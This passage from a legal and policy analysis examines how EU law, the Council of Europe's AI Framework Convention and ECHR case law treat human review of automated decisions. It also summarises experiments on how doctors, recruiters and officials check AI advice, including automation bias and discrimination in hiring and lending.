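| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), information about automated decisions | Knowing and understanding | Before contesting; generally limited to decisions under Article 22 |
| GDPR Article 22(3), human intervention | Contesting and being heard by someone with authority | Before repair, since the reviewer may confirm the decision |
| AI Act Article 26(11), notice | Knowing | Before understanding |
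| AI Act Article 86, explanation | Understanding | Before contesting |
| AI Act Article 85, complaint | Reporting a breach | Before being heard, since the authority need not rule on the individual case |
| Platform Work Directive Article 11, explanation and review | All five, for platform workers | At the border of a state that has not transposed it, and where the platform upholds its own decision |

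Somebody outside platform work must therefore combine rights, and each request takes time. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has one month to act on a request and can extend this by two months if necessary. Suppose a bank's software cancels a customer's overdraft on 1 March. He asks for an explanation the same day, waits for the reply, and then asks for human intervention. The bank could answer the second request as late as 1 May without missing a deadline, or 1 September if it can justify both extensions. He could save time by making both requests together, but he would be arguing without knowing the reasons. The GDPR does not require the bank to restore the overdraft in the meantime.

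Some people never take the first step, such as the jobseeker whom a profiling tool wrongly sends to a website. As far as he knows, nobody has refused him anything, so a general notice that the job centre uses AI is unlikely to prompt him to ask what he missed. Individual rights work best for people who have lost something visible, such as a payment or an account. Checks by the overseer or an auditor matter much more for people who lose a chance they never heard about.

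When a claimant objects to a decision, national law largely determines whether the decision is suspended until the objection is resolved. In Germany an objection usually suspends an administrative decision, with exceptions that include some benefits. In the Netherlands it usually doesn't, so a claimant who needs the money in the meantime has to ask a court for an interim order. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits case waited years for repayment. The Council of Europe's instruments, including Articles 14 and 15 of the Framework Convention on remedies and safeguards, also leave much of this to national law.

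## What the Council of Europe's instruments require

The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, does not mention human oversight. On a plain reading, a state can comply without requiring that anyone be able to override an AI system, and a benefit claimant can't use the treaty to demand that a person look at his file again. The first draft contained a right to human review, but negotiators removed it. Human oversight appears only as a recommendation in the commentary on the treaty. Some lawyers argue that human rights law requires human oversight anyway.

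### What the Convention's articles require

Most of the duties in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state or organisation that ratifies it (a Party) may rely on laws it already has. Switzerland, for example, could point to its Data Protection Act, which lets people ask for a person to review certain fully automated decisions. In the treaty's Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that a Party may also use guidance and other measures without legal force.

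Article 8 of the Framework Convention requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The oversight it requires is mainly institutional. The Explanatory Report's examples include audits, certification, data protection authorities, equality bodies and technical standards. The report only encourages Parties to include human oversight among their mechanisms. A state could therefore satisfy Article 8 by having an auditor examine a benefits office's fraud score every year, even if no official could overrule the score in a particular case.

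Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance with the Convention. The body must have the necessary powers, expertise and resources, so a regulator with three staff and no power to inspect a police force would not meet this standard.

Article 15 of the Framework Convention comes closest to requiring human oversight. Where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", each Party must ensure that the people affected have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights. But these need only accord with "the applicable international and domestic law", and according to the Explanatory Report the Convention creates no new human rights. Article 15 therefore mainly requires states to make existing safeguards work when AI is involved. If a country's law already lets claimants put their case to an official before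 losing a benefit, the benefits office can't drop that step because software now selects the claimants.

Article 14 of the Framework Convention concerns remedies, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act. Parties must make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. They must also ensure that:

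- organisations document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and share it with authorised bodies and, where appropriate, the people affected;
- this information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where relevant, the use of the system itself;
- those people can effectively complain to the competent authorities.

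This goes further than Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people only to an explanation. If a system wrongly counted a claimant's student loan as income, the state would have to make sure he learns enough to challenge the suspension of his payment, and perhaps the office's use of the score. The Explanatory Report adds that an effective remedy must be capable of directly remedying the situation. But the remedy is only for violations of human rights, which might include a wrongly stopped benefit but usually not a badly ranked CV.

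The Explanatory Report leaves each Party to judge whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and when the system has "substantially informed" a decision. A government could argue that a fraud flag that only sends a file to an official doesn't substantially inform the official's decision. That would be hard to reconcile with what is known about automation bias, which the report itself describes, in its comments on discrimination, as people ignoring their own contrary judgement and validating outputs without question.

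Article 16 requires Parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating AI risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of people whose rights may be affected. Parties must also assess whether uses they consider incompatible with human rights need a moratorium, a ban or some other measure. This assessment would be the natural place to deal with a use that nobody can oversee properly, though the treaty leaves the decision to each Party.

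### How the right to human review disappeared

The Council of Europe's preparatory committee on AI wanted the treaty to require more than it does. In December 2020 it listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later it recommended that the treaty at least give people a right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI made or informed. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces what happened to this idea.

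The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a proposal by the chair of the negotiating committee, included a right to human review in Article 7(2). It covered any decision affecting a person's human rights, legal rights or interests that an AI system took or "substantially informs". This was broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a claimant could have requested review even if an official had signed the decision. Article 7(4) added a right, where appropriate, to deal with a human in addition to or instead of an AI system. However, the draft left the exercise of both rights to domestic law and allowed restrictions for reasons such as national security or the country's economic well-being, so a reluctant government could have weakened them considerably.

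Similar provisions remained in Article 20 of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in July after the first reading, dropped the right to human review but kept the option of dealing with a human. By December the draft had lost that option too and only recognised the importance of "human review/oversight", with those words in brackets. Negotiators had removed the bracketed words as well by the end of the third and final reading in March 2024.

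As the treaty talks neared their end, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard of the right to human review of automated decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft in April 2024 but, Amoroso reports, unanimously urged ministers to restore a reference to human review in Article 15. The ministers adopted the treaty in May without that reference.

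The public record doesn't show why the right disappeared. Amoroso relies on a press report that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. He also cites critics who believe that the negotiators weakened the text to win signatures from countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. *The CoE Convention on AI*, a critical article from the AI policy organisation CAIDP, mentions another press report that the American delegation opposed publishing the first draft. This suggests that the delegation wanted to keep the talks private, but it doesn't show the delegation's view of human review.

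In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan listed Articles 7(2) and 7(4) among 16 provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and whose feasibility it doubted. At least one government therefore had doubts nearly a year before the right was dropped, but this does not show that Japan's objection was decisive.

The negotiators may also have had a more general reason for dropping the right to human review. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the July 2023 draft also dropped other concrete rights, such as access to records of a system's use, and the defined term "AI subject" for the people who held them. Removing the right to human review was therefore part of a wider move from individual rights to duties on states. That move fits the choice of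 a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states to decide how to implement them. It would also make sense if governments disliked enforceable rights, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

More evidence may not emerge soon. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents, and it replied in April 2025 that they were not publicly accessible. Amoroso thinks the closed meetings departed from the Council of Europe's usual practice. Stoyanova disagrees and notes that governments rejected a proposal to publish such records as early as the 1960s. Her evidence on this point seems stronger, but the secrecy still makes the treaty harder to interpret.

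### Paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report

The drafters did keep human oversight in their commentary on Article 15. According to paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, "effective procedural guarantees should, for instance, include human oversight". This includes review by people before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also respond to its human operator and have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and its overseers should have the necessary "competence, training and authority".

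Most of paragraph 103's wording on constraints and overseers matches recital 73 of the AI Act almost exactly. But Article 26(2) of the Act also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support, which paragraph 103 omits. Amoroso points out that the Explanatory Report doesn't address the organisation in which the overseer works, where time pressure, deference to superiors or punitive tracking of mistakes can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. An official could have the competence, training and authority that paragraph 103 mentions and still have only two minutes per file.

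Paragraph 103 does not bind anyone, because it uses "should", which signals a recommendation, whereas Article 15 uses "shall". The words "for instance" also make oversight only one example among other possible safeguards. The Explanatory Report states at the start that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help people to understand it.

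Lawyers still have to decide how much weight the Explanatory Report carries. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. As supplementary means, the interpreter may use preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text is ambiguous, obscure or leads to an unreasonable result.

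An explanatory report can be part of a treaty's context if governments wrote and accepted it together. Amoroso thinks the disclaimer rules this out here and treats the Explanatory Report as supplementary, while Stoyanova thinks it could also count as context. The difference probably matters little, because giving a recommendation more weight does not make it a duty. Amoroso (2026) again concludes in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* that oversight is the preferred way to implement Article 15, and perhaps the model example, but is not mandatory.

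Amoroso infers from the drafting history that human oversight was the main safeguard the drafters had in mind. A government could use the same history against him, because if the earlier drafts count as supplementary material, an interpreter must also consider that states removed a right to human review from them. That right would be difficult to read back into the vaguer words that replaced it. The history better supports a modest reading, in which a state that provides no human oversight should be able to show what other effective safeguard it offers.

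### Whether human rights law requires oversight anyway

Amoroso then looks beyond the treaty to the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds all the Council of Europe's member states. The ECHR forbids states to violate rights and also gives them positive obligations, which are duties to protect people. For example, a state must not poison a town's water, and it must regulate factories that could do so.

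He argues that states must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. AI systems that take or inform decisions about people create such risks, because they make strange errors, invent information and can be manipulated. People make mistakes too, but different ones, because they understand what a case is about and what a decision will do to someone. A human check can therefore catch errors that a technical check would miss. Since nothing else can do this at present, he concludes that states have a positive obligation to require human oversight.

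The first step is well supported, although Amoroso cites scholarship for it rather than discussing a particular judgment. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger about two years earlier. The Court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, with rules suited to the particular risk. It has applied similar reasoning to industrial pollution that harms people's private lives. A welfare score poses a different kind of danger, but it can foreseeably leave people without money for rent, so extending the duty to AI seems reasonable.

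A duty of human oversight is harder to derive from a duty to regulate. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), on deadly mudslides, the Court said that states may in principle choose their means, and that a state which fails to take one measure may still fulfil its duty by another. A government could reduce the risk from a fraud score by testing it on past cases, barring it from stopping payments, or not using it. Human oversight would be obligatory only if these alternatives were inadequate. Amoroso dismisses purely technical safeguards, such as systems that check themselves, but he doesn't consider limits on use, which may protect people better.

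His argument also depends on people catching the errors. He asserts that a human in the process can prevent or mitigate most AI failures, but he cites no experiments that measured this. If officials usually approve wrong scores, requiring their approval would not fulfil a duty to protect. The argument therefore supports oversight only to the extent that oversight works, which is a much stricter standard than a rule about who signs a decision.

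The Court has sometimes insisted on a specific practical control. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her patient file at the hospital where she both worked and received treatment. She couldn't prove it, because the hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations and identified the department rather than the person. The Court found that the state had failed to protect her private life, since the hospital had not adequately controlled access to her file. Similarly, a claimant may be unable to show that an official never opened his file if the office's AI logs record only the score and the final decision.

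The Court has also objected to mechanical decisions made by people. In *Jabari v. Turkey* (2000), the authorities rejected the asylum claim of an Iranian woman who feared being stoned to death for adultery, because she had filed it more than five days after arriving. The Court held that the "automatic and mechanical application" of so short a deadline conflicted with the protection against inhuman treatment. In later cases it required a remedy that automatically suspends removal when someone faces such a risk. An asylum office would probably fail the test in *Jabari* if it let software reject claims without individual examination, or if its officials approved every rejection without reading it.

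*Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) involved electronic evidence, though not AI. Turkish courts convicted a former teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation largely because data from the intelligence service indicated that he had used the messaging app ByLock. The Court found that they had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the offence. It also found that the proceedings were unfair, even though judges had been in charge throughout, because he had not been given a genuine opportunity to challenge the data.

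In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court addressed facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram and appear to have used facial recognition to identify him. A few days later they arrested him in the metro, apparently after live facial recognition had located him. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition. The European Court accepted his claim that they had used it, partly because nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly they found him.

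In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The Court said that states using facial recognition need detailed rules on its scope and strong safeguards against abuse, especially if it operates live. The Russian government had cited no procedural safeguards, such as authorisation procedures, supervisory control or available remedies.

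*Glukhin* gives Amoroso's argument only limited support. The system seems to have identified the right man, so an officer who carefully checked the match would have confirmed it. People chose the pictures, made the arrest and imposed the fine. The fault was using a highly intrusive tool against a peaceful protester, with no law to prevent it. The Court also treated the case as an interference by the state, so it did not have to consider the state's positive obligations. Most of the missing safeguards it named were institutional, and it did not rule on whether a person must verify a match before police act on it.

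In some settings, human review is itself an intrusion, and more of it would not protect the people affected. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case on the mass interception of communications, the Court considered that the need for safeguards is greatest at the end of the process, when an analyst examines material about a particular person. It required independent authorisation from the start, supervision, and independent review afterwards.

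Article 6 of the ECHR already provides one kind of human review by giving people access to an independent court in disputes over many welfare benefits, whether an official or a machine made the decision. A court can correct the error in the student loan case, but perhaps only after a year without the money. Article 6 does not cover decisions on asylum or expulsion, where people have to rely on the right to an effective remedy in Article 13.

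The Court does not appear to have decided whether the ECHR requires a person to check an AI output before it affects someone, whether anyone has a right to review by an official rather than a judge, or how thorough a check must be. On the existing judgments, a duty to have a person examine each case looks most likely in asylum and expulsion, where mistakes can be fatal. The argument for some effective safeguard is strong in welfare and policing, but the Court might well let states choose which. The argument is weaker still for hiring by private firms.

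### Convention 108+ and the non-binding instruments

The Council of Europe's data protection law has a more specific rule. Convention 108, a binding treaty from 1981, has no rule on automated decisions, but a 2018 protocol would add one. Article 9 of the amended version, known as Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing, unless someone takes their views into consideration. The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

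Article 9 is narrower than paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report because it is limited to solely automated decisions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't expressly mention human intervention, though it is hard to see how an office could properly consider a claimant's letter without a person reading it. A second right in Article 9 is broader, allowing people to ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even if an official took the final decision. Stoyanova notes that the Framework Convention has no provision similar to Article 9.

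Convention 108+ will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force, which requires 38 ratifications. It still had fewer than that in 2025. Its explanatory report has a firmer status than the Framework Convention's because, as Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it as part of the context for interpreting the treaty. The Committee could have done the same for the Framework Convention's report in 2024, in which case the drafters' disclaimer would have made little sense.

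The strongest wording on human review is in a non-binding text, Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in April 2020 to advise member states on the human rights effects of algorithmic systems. It recommends that people who contest a decision should have an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of obtaining a non-automated decision, and that they should not be able to waive this right. A claimant with all of these would be better off than under Article 86 of the AI Act. In this recommendation, governments endorsed most of what they later left out of the treaty.

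HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The researcher David Leslie presented an outline of it to the negotiators in September 2022 (Council of Europe, 2022), and the committee adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. An assessor examines the context of a system, consults the people it may affect, weighs how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms are, and plans how to avoid or reduce them. The plan can include human oversight, but the assessor might conclude that the harm is too serious for oversight to address.

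Article 11 of the Zero Draft would have given such a method legal force by requiring states to base their risk assessments on a model in an appendix. Turkey assumed in its comments that this model was HUDERIA. Article 16 of the final treaty requires assessment but lets each Party choose the method, so a state may use HUDERIA, an impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, or a method of its own.

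The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* (2026) is also guidance. It can help officials apply existing human rights law to AI, but a government that ignores it breaks no legal duty unless it also breaches a treaty such as the ECHR.

### Private companies and national security

The Zero Draft applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Governments disagreed about covering private actors. Switzerland wanted the treaty to take account of the different responsibilities of public and private bodies. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, an introduction to leaked documents, notes that British officials, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, which seemed to match the United States' position. The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission took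 the opposite view, arguing that discrimination is no less frequent or damaging in the private sector.

Under the final text of Article 3 of the Framework Convention, companies acting on behalf of public authorities come under the full set of obligations. If a city council pays a firm to score benefit claims, the state must ensure that the firm's system complies. For other companies, such as banks or supermarkets that use AI in recruitment, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or take other appropriate measures. The Explanatory Report allows these other measures to be voluntary. Stoyanova reports that Norway has chosen to apply the principles and obligations.

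The EU will implement the whole Framework Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, according to the Council of the EU's decision on signing it. The EU's declaration names the AI Act as its means of applying the treaty's principles to companies. Article 27(2) of the treaty supports this arrangement by requiring EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with one another, without prejudice to the treaty's object and purpose.

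The arrangement gives private employers in the EU stricter oversight duties than the treaty would, at least for high-risk systems. It could leave gaps elsewhere, because the Convention has no list of high-risk uses and can cover any AI system that could interfere with human rights. For example, the Commission's draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for benefit decisions from the AI Act's high-risk duties. If a summary omits a serious illness, the official relies on it, and the tool significantly affects the claimant's rights, the Convention still requires effective safeguards, which the EU would have to find in the GDPR or national law.

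A Party need not apply the Framework Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers ordinary law enforcement unless national security interests are at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they serve other purposes. If an intelligence service and a traffic police unit use the same facial recognition software, the exemption covers only the service's national security work. Governments may be tempted to describe protest policing as national security, but the ECHR would still apply, because it covers national security measures and requires them to have a legal basis and be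 necessary and proportionate. The anti-extremism police who looked for Glukhin would therefore have gained little by calling their search a national security measure.

### The two regimes compared

| Matter | AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers and deployers, public and private | States that ratify, and the EU; companies only through the measures that each Party takes |
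| What triggers the duty | Classification of a system as high-risk | Potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; for Article 15 safeguards, a significant impact on human rights |
| Human oversight | Express duty in Articles 14 and 26 | No express duty; recommended in the Explanatory Report |
| What a person can claim | Notice, an explanation and a complaint to an authority | What national law provides, which should include information sufficient to contest a decision, a complaint and, for human rights violations, a remedy |
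| Who enforces it | National authorities and the AI Office, with fines | A national oversight body; Parties also report to a conference of all Parties |
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for it | Parties need not apply the treaty |

The AI Act is much more precise about what an office must do before and during the use of a system, while the Framework Convention deals more with what happens afterwards, when someone wants to contest the result. A benefits office could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still leave a claimant without a prompt way to restore a payment stopped by mistake. If the mistake violated his rights, this would be hard to reconcile with Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention. A state could also offer good appeals under the Convention but do nothing to help officials catch errors before payments stop.

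Suppose the United Kingdom ratifies the Convention and, once it is in force, a British office wrongly stops a claimant's benefit because of an AI score. The claimant could not bring a case under the Convention before the European Court of Human Rights, because the treaty gives individuals no such route, and he could not use the AI Act. He would have to challenge the decision in the British courts. If he lost, he could apply to that court under the ECHR and argue that the state had failed to protect him by providing no effective human check.

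In that case, the Framework Convention could still help him. Stoyanova expects it to guide the development of human rights standards, and the European Court often relies on other treaties when it interprets the ECHR. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court took account of international instruments that Turkey had not ratified. It could cite paragraph 103 in a future judgment finding that the ECHR requires human oversight, at least for some decisions. States would then have the duty that the negotiators left out of the Framework Convention, whether or not they had ratified that treaty.

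## What experiments show about people checking AI output

A duty of human oversight protects a claimant only if the official checking a system's output notices errors, and if her corrections make decisions more accurate and fairer. Experiments can test both because the researchers usually know the right answers and often plant the errors themselves. In recent experiments, professionals caught some wrong outputs but followed many others, and they also rejected much correct advice.

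### Doctors and faulty advice from language models

Much of the newest evidence comes from medicine, where answers can usually be checked against an agreed diagnosis. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the first group scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

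All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Few benefits offices are likely to offer their staff as much. The physicians could choose whether to look at the AI's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The group given faulty recommendations still had sound ones on three cases, so the gap between the groups on the faulty cases was probably wider than the average gap. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

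In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with the sources it cited, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

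In 48 of those decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31. The citations seemed to matter a lot. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive citations were not assigned at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. CORA was right far more often when a citation supported its answer, which is why a misleading citation is hard to resist. A benefits official might react in the same way to a fraud flag that quotes a line from a bank statement, even if the line records a student loan.

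Chanda and colleagues don't call this automation bias, because people who simply deferred to the system would have given up nearly all their correct answers. The physicians distinguished between good and bad advice, but not well enough.

Harm from wrong output can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial, run by the model's own developers, in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without its help. They adopted a wrong output that made the diagnosis worse in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. However, the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors led to a worse diagnosis. The pathologists would presumably have got some of the 120 wrong without help, so the rate among errors they could have caught must be higher. The low overall rate depends heavily on the model's accuracy,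 and an office whose fraud score is often wrong cannot count on the same result.

People also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an older model. The physicians with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

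### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending

The largest recent experiment on oversight and discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, half in Italy and half in Germany, to choose whom to hire or lend to.

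The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public whom the researchers recruited in the two countries in February 2023. In the first task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict from applicants' characteristics who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

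That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. The researchers assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use the fair system and 477 to use the generic one. Those using a system saw a grade for each applicant and the characteristics that had raised or lowered it. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

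Professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the system's preference was strongest. They followed the generic system as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more. According to the JRC's figures, ignoring the advice cost them money.

| Average result | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
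| Lending: repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: repaid if they had followed the system | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved if they had followed the system | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked at random, and access to either system didn't significantly improve their choices.

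The professionals mostly overrode the generic system, but its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic system, according to the published paper, it turned into discrimination against women, and Italians also became less likely to be chosen. The JRC's longer account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious about gender in its detailed analysis. It reports that the generic system mainly offset the existing preference for women, with a bias against them appearing among male professionals. The harm to Italians is the firmer result because both versions report it.

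Advice that people follow barely more than half the time can still change who gets a job, because the system pushes in the same direction every time, while professionals' reasons for overriding it vary. If two equally good applicants would each win half of 1,000 contests, a nudge of five percentage points toward one gives that applicant 550 wins and the other 450, though no single choice looks suspicious.

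Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain nationality or gender also tended to choose it, about as much with either system as without one. German professionals still favoured Germans when they used the fair system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, more than automation bias. The distinction hardly matters to a rejected applicant, because the professionals neither filtered out the system's bias nor let the fairer system correct their own.

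They also seem not to have noticed. Despite the explicit warning, users of the generic system rated it as highly for fairness as users of the fair system rated theirs. Professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other professionals. An office would therefore learn little by asking its staff whether they think critically about a score.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right.

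The EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, but it gave the professionals little chance to use their skills. They had six facts about each stranger, with no CV or conversation, and the job was adding numbers. A recruiter who knows the job and reads the whole application might see why a particular low grade is wrong, but would still have no obvious way to see that the system grades Italians lower in general.

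### Noticing a pattern from single cases

Other hiring experiments suggest that people rarely notice such patterns. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had 294 participants act as hiring managers in 60 decisions, first alone, then with advice that favoured one gender, then alone again. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the advice 70% of the time. Only eight participants detected the gender bias. After the advice stopped, those who had received no explanations kept choosing in line with the bias.

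The effect can be even larger when race is involved. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and co-authors (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI advice that preferred candidates of a particular race. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose across the groups at equal rates.

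The difference between 90% and the JRC's 55% probably has much to do with the candidates. In both of these studies, participants often had to choose between people who were about equally good on paper, so the recommendation could decide the choice. In the JRC's experiment, the applicants differed visibly, for example in income or interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons for choosing. A real shortlist often contains several people whom a recruiter can barely tell apart, and a biased ranking would have the most influence on the choice between them.

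### Earlier experiments

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court date if released before trial. Participants who saw a statistical risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate either they or the score had been. Using the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

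Two years later, Green and Chen tested the decisions as well as the predictions of 2,140 lay participants. Risk scores improved the predictions but also made people give more weight to risk in their decisions. In the bail task, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a second task, on government loans for home improvements, it reduced aid by 8.3%. An official could therefore become better at estimating fraud and still treat claimants more harshly than the law intends, because the score shifts her attention from hardship to fraud.

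Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants considered a decision about teachers' contracts and saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment (605 people), they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second (904 people) confirmed this but found that people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a greater inclination to follow the algorithm nor a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matched stereotypes.

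The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, which seems plausible, but nobody knows how long such alertness lasts. The experiments also define automation bias as deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so an official who trusts both too much, but equally, would not show it.

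Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports similar results from a Dutch experiment with a mock predictive policing system. Police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. Such officers could correct some absurd outputs, but they would be less likely to question a wrong one that confirmed a prejudice.

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small. The losses arose in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show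 gains.

The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI did better, people made its results worse. People who are good at a task seem to know when to overrule the system, while those who are worse at it than the system seem to overrule it at the wrong times. The meta-analysis doesn't quite support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because it measures the loss against the AI alone. If a system's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and the accuracy of people using it rises from 72% to 85%, the combination now does worse than the AI alone, but more people get the right decision.

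The meta-analysis is strong evidence that adding a person does not always improve a decision. It is weaker evidence about whether a person protects rights, because the pooled figure mostly gives all errors equal weight.

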